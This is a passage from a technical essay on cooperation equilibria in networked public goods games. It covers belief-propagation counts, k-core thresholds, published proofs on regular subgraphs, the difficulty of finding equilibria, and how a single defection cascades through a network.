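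Just above 0.8, the players cannot all cooperate. A player with six neighbours needs exactly five punishers, but in about 6 per cent of cases all six neighbours need her as a punisher. She can have mutual threats with only five of them, so the sixth has one punisher too few and defects, which leads the rest of the cluster to defect too.

The threshold is probably 7/9 (about 0.78) or 0.8 rather than exactly 0.79, and the argument about chains points to 0.8. The number of punishers is a whole number, so it can change only when x times some player's degree passes a whole number. Between 7/9 and 0.8, this happens only for players with 14 or more neighbours, fewer than one player in ten thousand.

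The claim that nothing else survives also has two small exceptions. Two players linked only to each other can cooperate at any x up to 1, and an Erdős–Rényi graph contains a few such pairs. Universal cooperation becomes possible slightly below x = 1. For example, if the best-connected player has twelve neighbours, then above x = 11/12 every player needs all their neighbours to cooperate, and universal cooperation meets the condition. At x = 1, cooperators earn nothing, and cooperation holds only if δ = 1.

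### Hubs cooperate more often

Erdős–Rényi graphs have few hubs (players with very many neighbours), so Dall'Asta and colleagues studied hubs on the scale-free network described earlier, which has 5,000 players and degrees from 2 to 70. About half the players in such a network have only two neighbours. Dall'Asta and colleagues calculated that, at x = 0.05, players with more neighbours are more likely to cooperate in a typical equilibrium. In a 2012 talk, they showed results for x = 0.025 and x = 0.1 and again concluded that hubs are more likely to cooperate.

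The belief propagation formulas explain why. Suppose all of a player's neighbours send her the same message μ, with odds r = μ/(1 − μ). When all equilibria count equally, she cooperates with probability

C(k, γ) r^γ / [1 + C(k, γ) r^γ].

At x = 0.05, players with up to 20 neighbours need one punisher, so the formula reduces to kr/(1 + kr). If μ = 0.3, the probability of cooperating is 0.46 for a player with two neighbours, 0.81 for one with ten, and 0.90 for one with twenty. A player with 21 neighbours needs two punishers, but there are 210 possible pairs, so the probability rises to 0.97. In the real network the messages differ between neighbours, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

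Rounding up also makes the condition much stricter for players with few neighbours. At x = 0.05, a player with 70 neighbours gives up 3.5 and needs four punishers, or about 6 per cent of her neighbours. A player with two neighbours gives up 0.1 and needs one punisher, or half of her neighbours.

The hub result is less certain than the others, because when a group's mutual threats depend on a hub, a foresighted player in that position might refuse to punish.

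### Who is linked to whom

Many social networks are assortative, meaning that well-connected people tend to know other well-connected people. In a disassortative network, hubs are linked mainly to players with few neighbours.

Dall'Asta and colleagues tested the effect of this pattern with a rewiring method from Noh's *Percolation transition in networks with degree-degree correlation* (2007). The method picks two links at random, say a–b and c–d, and proposes to replace them with a–c and b–d. Such a swap changes who is linked to whom, but everyone keeps the same number of neighbours.

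Whether the method accepts a swap depends on a parameter J and on the sum, over all links, of the product of the two players' degrees. A positive J favours a high sum, which occurs when hubs are linked to hubs. A negative J favours a low sum. At J = −1, for example, the probability of accepting a swap that raises the sum by 10 is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

Dall'Asta and colleagues set x = 0.1 and compared a scale-free network of the same size and degrees as before with an assortative version (J = 0.1) and a strongly disassortative one (J = −1). The assortative network had more equilibria and a higher typical density of cooperators than the original. In the disassortative network, equilibria with a high density of cooperators disappeared, which they attribute to a mismatch between the conditions on hubs and those on their low-degree neighbours.

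At x = 0.1 per neighbour, the low-degree players are the ones left out of cooperation, even though hubs need more punishers. At a fixed cost of 1.5, the hub of the star would have too few punishers, because a spoke can never gain from cooperating and so none of the hub's five neighbours can punish it.

In a network where every link joins a hub with twenty neighbours to an ordinary player with two, there are ten ordinary players per hub. Each ordinary player needs one punisher, which must be a hub, but each hub accepts exactly two, so at most three players in every eleven (27 per cent) can cooperate. If the ordinary players were instead linked to each other in even-length rings, they could all pair up and the hubs could form loops among themselves, so everyone could cooperate.

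The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the network of 5,000 players. In its most disassortative form, players with two neighbours would be linked almost entirely to hubs with twelve or more. Players with two neighbours make up 52 per cent of the population, but the hubs can sustain mutual threats with only about 13 per cent of the population, so at least 39 per cent of all players would have to defect.

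The assortative result is harder to check because belief propagation is less accurate on networks with many triangles. In Noh's simulations, assortative rewiring produced a tightly connected core of high-degree players with branches of low-degree players. The scale-free network has about 90 players with more than 20 neighbours, and they average 34 each. If most of their links were to one another, more than a third of the possible pairs among them would be linked, and such a core contains many triangles.

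### Clustered networks

Triangles and other short loops are common in social networks. Belief propagation gives poor approximations on such networks, according to Newman, and its messages may cycle or change chaotically instead of converging. The calculations on random graphs therefore provide little evidence about how clustering affects cooperation.

The effect can be large. In an extreme case, the population consists of separate groups of five, and everyone in a group is linked to everyone else in it. Each player has four neighbours, as in the random regular graphs discussed earlier, and we can list all the equilibria of one group. At a cost of 2.5, for instance, any four of the five players can cooperate in equilibrium, so each group has five cooperative equilibria and one without cooperation.

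| Cost X | Density, random graph | Density, groups of five | Entropy, random graph | Entropy, groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.635 | 0.615 | 0.661 | 0.652 |
| 1.5 | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.588 | 0.728 |
| 2.5 | 0.935 | 0.667 | 0.317 | 0.358 |

Clustering makes little difference at a cost of 0.6. At 2.5 it removes the critical mass, because four players can cooperate on their own while everyone else defects. A random graph with the same degrees and cost has a critical mass, which Dall'Asta and colleagues put at about 80 per cent of the population. The first-moment count shows only that it is at least 39 per cent. The groups of five also have more equilibria, but the typical one contains fewer cooperators. Which network supports more cooperation therefore depends on which of the three meanings of "more cooperation" we use.

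Belief propagation does not capture this difference. If all messages start out equal, its equations depend only on the number of neighbours and the number of punishers each player needs, so it gives the random-graph values for both networks. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, compared networks ranging from separate, fully linked groups to a random regular graph and found that network structure had no significant effect on people's average contributions.

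More recent methods can take short loops into account. In one that Newman describes, each player receives messages from everyone on the short loops around her as well as from her direct neighbours. The method considers all combinations within this neighbourhood and assumes independence only outside it. Its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours, even on trees, where the extra work is unnecessary. *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (Hack, 2025) proposes a version that does extra work only where loops require it. This version is exact on networks with only short loops and approximate on those that also have long ones. Such methods could in principle count collaborative equilibria on clustered networks.

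### Long, thin networks

In their talk, Dall'Asta and colleagues concluded that cooperation is easier on trees and densely connected graphs, and harder on networks that can be disconnected, such as nearly one-dimensional ones. This conclusion is about whether threats are credible when players foresee chains of defections. It does not mean that trees have many equilibria, and at a fixed cost above 1 they have none with any cooperation.

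In a thin network of seven players in a row, each player is linked to the two nearest players on either side. The cost of cooperating is 0.375 per neighbour. Players 3, 4 and 5 have four neighbours, so each has a total cost of 1.5 and needs two punishers. Players 2 and 6 have three neighbours, so each has a total cost of 1.125 and also needs two. Players 1 and 7 have two neighbours, so each has a total cost of 0.75 and needs one. Neighbours can therefore threaten to punish each other all along the row, and everyone cooperates.

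Now player 4 defects. If player 3 stops cooperating to punish player 4, player 2 will stop too, and then player 1. Player 3 would save a cost of 1.5 but lose the contributions of players 1 and 2, so a player 3 who foresees this keeps cooperating. Player 5 keeps cooperating for the same reason on the other side of the row. Player 4 therefore goes unpunished and earns 4 per round instead of 2.5.

Belief propagation would count this arrangement as an equilibrium because it satisfies the condition for nearsighted players, so its count of equilibria is too high on such a network. Cooperation is still possible on the same row when players look ahead. For example, players 3, 4 and 5 can cooperate as a triangle.

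Players with better strategies could sustain universal cooperation on this row. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studied players who see only their neighbours' actions but can send them messages. He proved that, subject to a standard technical condition, a folk theorem holds for all payoff functions if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. The row of seven passes this test. Removing player 4 splits the chain of threats, but the network stays connected because players 3 and 5 are linked to each other.

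When every two players in a network lie on a common loop, a report about a defector can travel by two routes, so no single liar can block it. In Benso's construction, the players spread the defector's name, then punish the defector for a limited time, and finally reward those who punished. The reward solves player 3's problem, but it requires far more coordination than a trigger strategy.

Distance can also make cooperation harder by delaying news. Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, analysed a different game, in which two players each have an agent at every location of a network. The agents at each location play one prisoner's dilemma, in random order, and warn the others if the opponent defects. With n locations and a longest delay of τ rounds, cooperation everywhere is an equilibrium if

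b ≤ c + (c − a)(n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / [(2n − τ)(τ + 1)],

where b is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, c the payoff from mutual cooperation and a the payoff from mutual defection.

Suppose n = 100, c = 3, a = 1, and a warning takes one round to cross a link. On a star, the longest delay is two rounds, and the condition holds for any b up to about 35. On a line, the longest delay is 99 rounds, and the condition fails for every b above 3, and therefore for every prisoner's dilemma. In the local contribution game, players respond only to neighbours they can see, so the length of the network causes no such delay.

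## How do the results compare with mean-field predictions?

A mean-field approximation ignores who is linked to whom and replaces each player's actual neighbours with an average over the population. It is far easier to calculate than belief propagation, but its accuracy depends on how much the details of the network matter. These details matter little when the cost is at most 2, so most of the comparison below uses a cost of 2.5, where each cooperator needs three punishers.

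### Everyone linked to everyone

Suppose first that every player is linked to every other. Any γ + 1 players can cooperate on their own, because each has exactly γ partners within the group. At a cost of 2.5 this takes four players, who make up 4 per cent of a population of 100 but 0.0004 per cent of a population of a million. Larger groups also work if they have an even number of members. Each player has three threats and each threat is shared by two players, so an odd group would not give a whole number of threats. Cooperation therefore requires a minimum number of cooperators, but no critical mass in the sense of a minimum fraction of the population.

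In a sparse network, the mean-field approximation gives every player the average number of neighbours, λ, and assumes that cooperators are spread evenly. If a fraction ρ of the population cooperates, each player has λρ cooperating neighbours. A cooperator needs at least γ of them, so

ρ ≥ γ/λ.

If each player has four neighbours and a cooperator needs three of them to punish defection, mean-field theory predicts that at least 75 per cent of the population must cooperate. This is too strict as a general limit, since the first-moment count on random regular graphs rules out only densities below 39 per cent. The mean-field calculation is wrong because it spreads cooperators evenly. When 40 per cent of players cooperate, the average player has 1.6 cooperating neighbours, but in an equilibrium every cooperator has at least three.

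The same formula underestimates how many links a network needs. It predicts that universal cooperation is possible whenever λ is at least γ. But in an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average of 3.2 neighbours, 38 per cent of players have fewer than three neighbours and so can never have three punishers. Their defection leaves some of their neighbours with too few punishers as well.

### Players with enough neighbours

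If we keep removing players who have fewer than γ remaining neighbours until no more can be removed, we are left with the γ-core, the largest subgraph in which every player has at least γ neighbours. Every collaborative equilibrium lies inside the γ-core, so if it is empty, universal defection is the only equilibrium.

To find out when an Erdős–Rényi graph has a core, follow a random link to the player at its end. Let P be the probability that she stays in the core provided that the player we came from does. She needs at least γ − 1 of her other neighbours to stay, and each of them does so with the same probability P. In a large Erdős–Rényi graph, the number of her other neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so the number who stay follows a Poisson distribution with mean λP. The probability that this number is at least γ − 1 is

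**P = 1 − e^(−λP) [1 + λP + (λP)²/2! + … + (λP)^(γ−2)/(γ−2)!].**

This is still a kind of mean-field equation, because it gives every neighbour the same average probability of staying. But it accounts for some players having more neighbours than others. Pittel, Spencer and Wormald proved that it gives the correct threshold for the core, according to *k-regular subgraphs near the k-core threshold of a random graph* (Mitsche, Molloy and Prałat, 2019).

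For γ = 3, writing x for λP turns the equation into

λ = x / [1 − e^(−x)(1 + x)].

The right-hand side is large when x is very small or very large, and its minimum is 3.3509, at x ≈ 1.793. If the average degree is below 3.3509, the only solution is P = 0, and the core is empty. At the minimum, P is about 0.535. A player belongs to the core if at least three of her neighbours stay, which happens with probability 0.268. The 3-core therefore appears suddenly, already containing about 27 per cent of the population.

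There is no such jump with one or two punishers. Pairs exist as soon as the network has links. For γ = 2 the equation is P = 1 − e^(−λP), which has a positive solution only when λ is above 1. This solution grows smoothly from zero as λ increases, and at λ = 1.1 the core still contains less than 2 per cent of the players. Pretti and Weigt give the same thresholds for the equilibria themselves, with λ above 0 for large numbers of pairs and λ = 1 for loops through a sizeable part of the population.

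A few small loops can occur below λ = 1. Letzter (2012), in *The property of having a k-regular subgraph has a sharp threshold*, gives the probability of at least one triangle in a large network as 1 − e^(−λ³/6), or about 11 per cent at λ = 0.9. Three players in such a triangle could cooperate at a cost of 1.5. Letzter also proved that, for γ of 3 or more, a slight increase in the average degree raises the probability of finding a γ-regular subgraph from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

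With three or more punishers, the required average degree exceeds γ, because a network needs some slack to make up for players with few neighbours. Prałat, Verstraëte and Wormald (2007), in *On the threshold for k-regular subgraphs of random graphs*, derived an approximation for large γ. With q = ln γ − ln 2π, the core appears at about

λ = γ + √(γq) + √(γ/q) + (q − 1)/3.

For γ = 100 this is about 123, while the simple mean-field condition gives 100. The gap grows more slowly than γ, so the simple condition's relative error shrinks as the cost rises.

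### Players with exactly enough punishers

The core condition allows players to have more than γ neighbours in the core. In an equilibrium, however, each cooperator must have exactly γ mutual threats. The first-moment count includes this requirement. For an Erdős–Rényi graph, we choose ρN cooperators, count the γ-regular networks that could join them, and multiply by the probability that all the necessary links exist. The entropy of the average count is then

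**s₁(ρ) = H(ρ) + (γρ/2)[ln(γλρ) − 1] − ρ ln γ!,**

where H(ρ) is again −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

For γ = 3, this is positive at some densities once λ exceeds about 2.36, well below the 3.3509 needed for a 3-core. The count therefore suggests equilibria in networks that cannot have any. At λ = 2.5, for instance, networks of a thousand players have more than 10²⁰ equilibria on average, yet almost none of these networks has a 3-core. The average is high because a tiny minority of networks, with unusually favourable links, have enormous numbers of equilibria. This problem does not arise on random regular graphs, where every player has the same number of neighbours.

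Most of the error disappears if we average only over networks whose cores have the same numbers of players with three, four, five or more neighbours in the core. The average count then becomes positive at λ = 3.3512. In *Regular subgraphs of random graphs*, Bollobás, Kim and Verstraëte (2006) used a refined first-moment argument to prove that for γ = 3 the core appears before the regular subgraphs do. Pretti and Weigt found that this proof rules out equilibria up to the same value of λ.

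With belief propagation, Pretti and Weigt found that the entropy becomes positive at λ = 3.3546. The estimates for three punishers are therefore:

| Calculation | Lowest average degree with cooperation |
|---|---|
| Mean field, everyone has the average number of neighbours | 3 |
| First-moment count over all networks | 2.36 |
| 3-core | 3.3509 |
| First-moment count within the core | 3.3512 |
| Belief propagation | 3.3546 |

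The last three values are very close. In a network of a million players, the core appears at about 1,675,000 links, and belief propagation predicts cooperation after roughly 1,850 more. Checking for the core is almost as good as the full calculation for judging whether a sparse network can support any cooperation at this cost, and it is much simpler.

The core gives a poorer estimate of how many players cooperate. About 24 per cent of all players cooperate in Pretti and Weigt's first equilibria. The core contains 29 per cent of players at that point, according to the core equation, so nearly a fifth of its members have to defect.

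### Why the solution appears before there are equilibria

For three punishers, the belief propagation equations have a solution with cooperation once λ reaches 3.3509, but its entropy is negative until λ reaches 3.3546. The solution appears at the same λ as the core because both depend on the same local test. A player sends a non-zero message only if at least γ − 1 of her other neighbours send her non-zero messages. Pretti and Weigt showed that the share of non-zero messages therefore satisfies the equation for P given above.

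A player who passes this test might be able to cooperate, as far as her surroundings show, but passing does not guarantee that everyone's requirements can be met at once. When the 3-core first appears, about 60 per cent of its members have exactly three neighbours in it, and each of them can cooperate only if all three are her punishers. The core equation also implies that a random link in the core, followed in a random direction, leads to one of these players with probability exactly one half.

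If a player has four neighbours in the core, all four may thus need her as a punisher. She can accept only three of them, so the fourth must defect. About 2 per cent of the members of the first core have more than three core neighbours, all of whom have only three core neighbours themselves. Any one of these members prevents the core from cooperating in full, and every defection leaves other players short of punishers.

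The entropy shows whether enough arrangements remain after all these conflicts. When the core appears, the first-moment count within it gives an entropy of about −0.001. In a network of 100,000 players, this corresponds to fewer than 10⁻⁴⁰ equilibria on average, so practically no such network has one. As λ rises, the core grows quickly and its members gain spare neighbours. This allows more ways to choose the threats, and the entropy rises until it reaches zero.

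The conflicts become much rarer if cooperators need four punishers. When the 4-core appears, at λ = 5.1494, it contains 44 per cent of the population. Only a third of its links lead to players with exactly four core neighbours, and only about 0.14 per cent of its members have more than four core neighbours, all of whom have exactly four themselves. The first-moment count within the core gives an entropy of about +0.06.

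Pretti and Weigt found that for γ = 4 and γ = 5, the belief propagation solution also has positive entropy as soon as it appears. They concluded that equilibria appear together with the core for every γ above 3, and that γ = 3 is a special case. They checked only these two values numerically, but the conflicts should become even rarer as γ rises.

The calculation also shows that, once equilibria exist, almost every link in the core is a mutual threat in some of them but not all. The core therefore shows which players could cooperate in some equilibrium, but not which of them could cooperate in the same equilibrium.

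### Random regular graphs with many neighbours

If every player in a random regular graph has K neighbours and K is at least γ, the whole network is its own core, so the core condition rules nothing out. Universal cooperation is almost always an equilibrium too, provided the number of players is even. *On a k-matching algorithm and finding k-factors in random graphs* (Anastos, 2021) cites a theorem by Robinson and Wormald that almost every large random regular graph with K of at least 3 contains K pairings of the whole population that share no links. Combining any γ of these pairings gives every player exactly γ punishers.

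What remains open is how few players can cooperate. On these graphs, belief propagation gave the equation

e^ε = C(K−1, γ−1) r^(γ−2) − C(K−1, γ) r^γ.

For γ of 3 or more, the right-hand side has a maximum, where the stable solution ends. Since C(K−1, γ) is (K − γ)/γ times C(K−1, γ−1), setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r² = (γ − 2)/(K − γ).

Substituting this into the formula for the density, ρ = (K/γ) · r²/(1 + r²), yields

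**ρ = K(γ − 2) / [γ(K − 2)].**

For K = 4 and γ = 3, the formula gives 2/3, as in the earlier calculation. For γ = 2 it gives 0, so it also reproduces the continuous transition for loops. As K grows, the density tends to 1 − 2/γ, which is 1/3 for three punishers and 1/2 for four.

Slides from a 2012 talk by Dall'Asta and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They state that for γ = 3 the range of densities without equilibria closes as K goes to infinity. They base this on an expansion for large K in which the density is approximately

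ρ ≈ 1 − (2/√3) e^ε K^(−3/2).

The expansion is correct if ε stays fixed while K grows, but it then describes equilibria in which nearly everyone cooperates. The stable solution ends where e^ε is about K^(3/2)/3. The second term is no longer small there, so the expansion fails and cannot show what happens to the density at the transition. According to the exact formula, that density stays above 1/3.

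The density that does go to zero is the one at which the first-moment entropy changes sign. For large K and γ = 3, the formula for s₁ on regular graphs gives

ρ ≈ (4e/3)/K³ ≈ 3.6/K³.

For other values of γ above 2, this density shrinks in proportion to K^(−γ/(γ−2)). The table compares the three candidates for the critical mass when cooperators need three punishers:

| Neighbours K | Mean field, 3/K | End of the stable solution | First-moment entropy is zero |
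|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.417 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.370 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.340 | 0.000004 |

Only the last column gives a firm lower limit, because almost no network has equilibria with a smaller, non-zero density. This limit is probably also close to the true minimum, since on regular graphs the first-moment formula agrees with belief propagation at fixed density. The conclusion that the gap closes is then right, but it does not follow from the stability of the solution.

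The last column also connects sparse networks to the fully connected population. When K is large but still much smaller than N, a random network of N players with K neighbours each contains on average about K⁶/(24N²) groups of four players all linked to each other. This average reaches one when K is about 1.7 times the cube root of N. When K is of this order, the minimum density of 3.6/K³ also corresponds to only a handful of players. In a population of a million, the critical mass therefore disappears once people have about 170 neighbours each, long before the network is fully connected.

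### What mathematicians have proved

The core gives a rigorous lower limit on the average degree at which equilibria appear in Erdős–Rényi graphs. Upper limits have been harder to find, but successive proofs have brought them closer to the core threshold. Bollobás and colleagues showed that γ-regular subgraphs almost certainly exist once the average degree exceeds roughly 4γ. For γ = 3 they proved a much better limit of 5.1494, the threshold of the 4-core.

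Prałat and colleagues then proved that, for sufficiently large γ, the (γ + 2)-core almost always contains a γ-regular subgraph that includes all the core's players, or all but one when γ and the number of players are both odd. The thresholds of successive cores are about 1 apart when γ is large, so this left the question open over an interval of about 2 in the average degree. Chan and Molloy (2012), in *(k + 1)-cores have k-factors*, halved that interval by proving the same for the (γ + 1)-core, again for large γ. Anastos extended their result to every γ of 2 or more by analysing an algorithm that builds the subgraph link by link, giving priority to players who are running out of usable links.

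These results give the following limits for small γ, with the core thresholds calculated from the equation for P:

| Punishers γ | Core appears (lower limit) | Share of players in the first core | Belief propagation | Next core appears (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3509 | 27% | 3.3546 | 5.1494 |
| 4 | 5.1494 | 44% | 5.1494 | 6.7993 |
| 5 | 6.7993 | 54% | 6.7993 | 8.3653 |

The proofs for large γ use a theorem by Tutte, which shows why the next core is easier to handle than the γ-core itself. Take a network in which everyone has at least γ neighbours. It has a γ-regular subgraph containing every player exactly when all pairs of non-overlapping sets of players, S and T, satisfy

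γ|S| + Σ(k − γ) ≥ e(S, T) + q(S, T).

Here |S| is the number of players in S, k is a player's number of neighbours, and e(S, T) is the number of links between S and T. The sum runs over the players in T. The last term, q, is a correction for odd numbers and is never negative. Apart from this correction, the condition compares the number of links between S and T with how many the players can use or leave unused. Each player in S can use at most γ links, and each player in T can leave only its spare links unused.

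Let γ = 3, and let S contain one player with four neighbours, each of whom has exactly three neighbours. These four neighbours form T. Nobody in T has a spare link, so the left-hand side is 3. The right-hand side is at least 4, so the condition fails. In the 4-core everyone has at least one spare link, so the left-hand side for the same player would be at least 7.

Almost every large γ-core contains many players like this one, so the whole core cannot cooperate. Mitsche and colleagues therefore removed them, along with other players likely to cause problems, and applied Tutte's theorem to the rest. They proved that, for sufficiently large γ, a γ-regular subgraph almost certainly exists once the average degree exceeds the core threshold by e^(−γ/300). For γ = 3,000, if that is large enough for their result to apply, this margin would be about 0.00005.

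The interval remains because removing players can set off a chain reaction. A player with exactly γ neighbours in the core drops out as soon as she loses one, and each of her other γ − 1 neighbours then loses a neighbour. When the core first appears, a random link leads to such a player with probability 1/(γ − 1), so each removal causes one more on average, which is just enough to remove the whole core. Slightly above the threshold, the chains are shorter. For large γ, the players who must be removed are also exponentially rare, so a tiny increase in the average degree is enough for the core to survive.

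There are also proofs about how many players must cooperate. For sufficiently large γ, *The first k-regular subgraph is large* shows that the first γ-regular subgraph to appear includes nearly all of the core, though it always leaves out some fixed share. The core contains nearly the whole population when γ is large. So does every γ-regular subgraph in Erdős–Rényi graphs whose average degree is above the core threshold but not much larger than γ. This is a rigorous form of critical mass, in which either almost everyone cooperates or nobody does at high costs in such networks. This is consistent with the vanishing minimum on regular graphs, where K was much larger than γ.

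The disagreement about where equilibria first appear is still open. Bollobás and colleagues conjectured that the core appears strictly before equilibria do for every γ of 4 or more, as it does for γ = 3, whereas Pretti and Weigt predicted that the two thresholds coincide. Chan and Molloy described the conflict as unresolved in 2012, and Mitsche and colleagues still posed it as a question in 2019. Their theorem allows either answer because it leaves a small interval above the core threshold undecided. The value of 3.3546 for γ = 3 is also unproven. Letzter proved that the change is abrupt but not where it occurs, so the threshold may not settle at a fixed average degree as the population grows.

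No proof published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled these questions. *Sharp thresholds for spanning regular subgraphs* (Zhukovskii, 2025) has the closest recent result, though for a different problem. It determines when a random network contains a particular regular graph, specified in advance, that includes every player. For almost all triangle-free graphs in which everyone has three neighbours, this requires an average degree of about 1.95 times the cube root of N, or about 195 in a population of a million. A collaborative equilibrium can instead use any pattern that gives each cooperator three punishers, and belief propagation predicts that such patterns exist from an average degree of 3.3546.

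## Can players find an equilibrium, and what does one defection do to it?

Universal defection is always an equilibrium and is trivial to find. Finding an equilibrium with cooperation can be much harder, because the players must settle both who cooperates and who punishes whom. A random network of a thousand players with four neighbours each has about 10¹³⁸ equilibria at a cost of 2.5. But there are about 10⁶⁰² ways to select from its 2,000 links, so a random selection has about a 1 in 10⁴⁶⁴ chance of being an equilibrium.

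### Which equilibria are easy to compute?

Any two linked players are enough if each cooperator requires one punisher, but if each requires two, we need a loop. We can find one by starting anywhere in the 2-core and walking along new links. The walk never reaches a dead end, so it must eventually return to a player it has already visited, which closes a loop.

The same approach fails with three punishers. Each new player on a walk needs one more partner, but each new member of a 3-regular group needs two more, so the number of partners still needed grows with the group. Pretti and Weigt note that deciding whether a network has any γ-regular group is NP-complete for γ ≥ 3. A computer can quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one on every network, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

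A theorem that Gérard Cornuéjols proved in 1988 helps explain where the boundary lies. Problems of this kind are easy if the permitted numbers of active links have no gap longer than one value. With two punishers the permitted numbers are zero and two, which leaves out only the value one, but with three they are zero and three, which leaves out both one and two. Dall'Asta and colleagues list planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, among the easy cases, but Iain Stewart proved in 1994 that the problem remains NP-complete on them when γ is 3.

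Deciding whether everyone can cooperate is easy for any number of punishers. *Finding long cycles in graphs* (Marinari, Semerjian and Van Kerrebroeck) describes how a theorem by Tutte does this for loops, by converting the question into whether a slightly different network can be divided into linked pairs. The conversion also works for higher γ. When each player has four neighbours and three punishers, the conversion isn't needed, because any division of the population into linked pairs gives an equilibrium. The hard part of the general problem is choosing who defects.

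NP-completeness also concerns the worst networks, and random ones can be much easier to solve. The algorithm that Anastos analysed in 2021 runs in time proportional to the network's size. For three punishers, it finds an equilibrium on almost every large Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree above 5.1494.

### Decimation and reinforcement

Belief propagation gives the probability that each link is active, but rounding these probabilities rarely produces an equilibrium. Decimation uses them one at a time:

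1. Run belief propagation until the messages settle.
2. Find the link whose probability is closest to 0 or 1, and fix it as inactive or active accordingly.
3. Fix any other links that now have only one possible value.
4. Run belief propagation again on the remaining links, and repeat.

Suppose we set ε = −1 to favour cooperation on the line Ann–Ben–Cleo–Dan, with a cost of 0.6. The two outer links are then active with probability 0.80 and the middle one with probability 0.10. The middle link's state is the most certain, so we fix it as inactive. This raises the probability that each outer link is active to 0.88, and fixing both as active gives the equilibrium in which all four cooperate. Other values of ε lead the search towards other densities. Dall'Asta and colleagues used this procedure, called decimation, to produce their examples with 40 players.

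On a network with loops, the probabilities are approximate, and an early mistake can leave no valid way to set the remaining links. For example, a player who has four neighbours and needs three punishers has no solution if one of her links is active and two are inactive. The usual remedy is to restart with different random messages.

Marinari and colleagues tested decimation by using it to place every player in a loop, so that everyone cooperates and has two punishers. To save time, they fixed all links with probabilities below 0.2 or above 0.9 in one step. They tried 15,000 random regular graphs with 100 to 1,600 players and three, four or five neighbours per player. In every graph they found a single loop through all the players, after about ten attempts on average. On networks that mixed two degrees, they found a set of loops covering everyone in at least 98.7 per cent of cases.

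Reinforcement gives each link a bias towards the value that currently looks more probable, but never fixes the link permanently. A bias of 0.3, for instance, multiplies the weight of the favoured value by 0.7 and that of the other by 0.3. After each round of messages, the algorithm updates each bias with a probability that grows over time, then checks whether the favoured values form a solution. In the version that Zdeborová and Mézard used, this probability is about 21 per cent at step 10 and 50 per cent at step 1,000. The messages settle without indicating a solution if the bias is too weak, and never settle if it is too strong.

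### Locked problems

In *Locked constraint satisfaction problems*, Zdeborová and Mézard (2008) tested both methods on locked problems, whose solutions are isolated points. A problem is locked if the permitted totals in each constraint never include two consecutive numbers and every variable appears in at least two constraints.

In one example, each constraint covers five yes-or-no variables and permits exactly one or three of them to be "yes". The difficulty depends on the average number of constraints each variable appears in. Solutions exist up to an average of 4.72, but above about 3.07 they are far apart as well as isolated. Reinforcement and local search both failed there. Local search changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated constraints. Decimation did much worse, succeeding in about 25 per cent of cases at an average of 2 and in fewer than 5 per cent at 2.3.

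The other locked problems in the study showed the same pattern, except for parity checks, which have a special structure that other methods can exploit. These results describe the best algorithms of 2008 and do not prove that the problems are hard for every algorithm.

Collaborative equilibria with two or more punishers meet both conditions, but this does not make them hard to find. Zdeborová and Mézard found no phase with widely separated solutions in their regular networks when every variable appeared in exactly two constraints, as links do. Reinforcement worked well where there was no such phase. However, an algorithm searching for collaborative equilibria could also end at universal defection, an outcome with no counterpart in their tests.

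The weakness of decimation is more likely to carry over. Zdeborová and Mézard imagined picking a random solution and revealing its variables one by one. In their example with two constraints per variable, the first 73 per cent determine all the rest, so any mistake among them leads to a contradiction later. For players with four neighbours and three punishers, the same calculation shows that only about 35 per cent of the links determine the rest. Restarts may still be enough, because placing everyone in loops is also a locked problem, and Marinari and colleagues solved it on nearly every network.

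### How far apart are the equilibria?

Dall'Asta and colleagues argue that locking makes cooperation fragile. They say that moving from one equilibrium to another requires at most about log N players to change when γ is below 3, but a fixed fraction of the population when γ is 3 or more, and they cite Zdeborová and Mézard for this. But Zdeborová and Mézard conjecture that the distance between solutions grows only with log N when the solutions do not form widely separated clusters. They found no such clusters when each variable appears in two constraints.

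A simple construction supports the conjecture. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and cooperates with three punishers. Swapping the active and inactive links along a loop where they alternate gives another equilibrium, because every player on the loop loses one punisher and gains another. On average there are about 24 such loops of ten players, however large the network is, and each gives a new equilibrium that differs from the original in only ten links.

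These swaps leave the set of cooperators unchanged, but small changes to it are also possible. If two cooperators stop cooperating together, each leaves three partners one punisher short. Chains of alternating links can connect the partners of one to the partners of the other, and swapping the links along these chains restores everyone's number of punishers. In a typical equilibrium, such chains branch about 2.35 times for every two links, so chains of order log N in length are enough.

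Because of the critical mass, at least 39 per cent of the players in this network must change together to get from universal defection to any equilibrium with cooperation.

### How a defection spreads

The distance to another equilibrium shows how small a repair could be if players agreed on it, but trigger strategies include no such agreement. A cooperator stops cooperating as soon as one of her punishers defects, and her other punishers stop in the next round. If players are nearsighted, defection spreads to everyone connected to the first defector by mutual threats. Cooperators outside this group keep cooperating.

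The table shows how many players have stopped cooperating, including the first defector. The last row is for a typical equilibrium among a thousand players with four neighbours each. It leaves out short loops, which would slow the cascade slightly.

| Group of mutual threats | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Rounds until all have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
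| Loop of 500 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 250 |
| 3-regular group of 936 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 94 | at least 9 |

With three punishers, one defection always does great damage on such a network. Each connected group of mutual threats is an equilibrium on its own, so it must contain at least 39 per cent of the population, which allows at most two groups. A typical equilibrium has only one, because a large random 3-regular graph is almost always connected. Dall'Asta and colleagues are therefore right that one defection will probably bring down all cooperation when γ is 3, although the distance between equilibria is not the reason.

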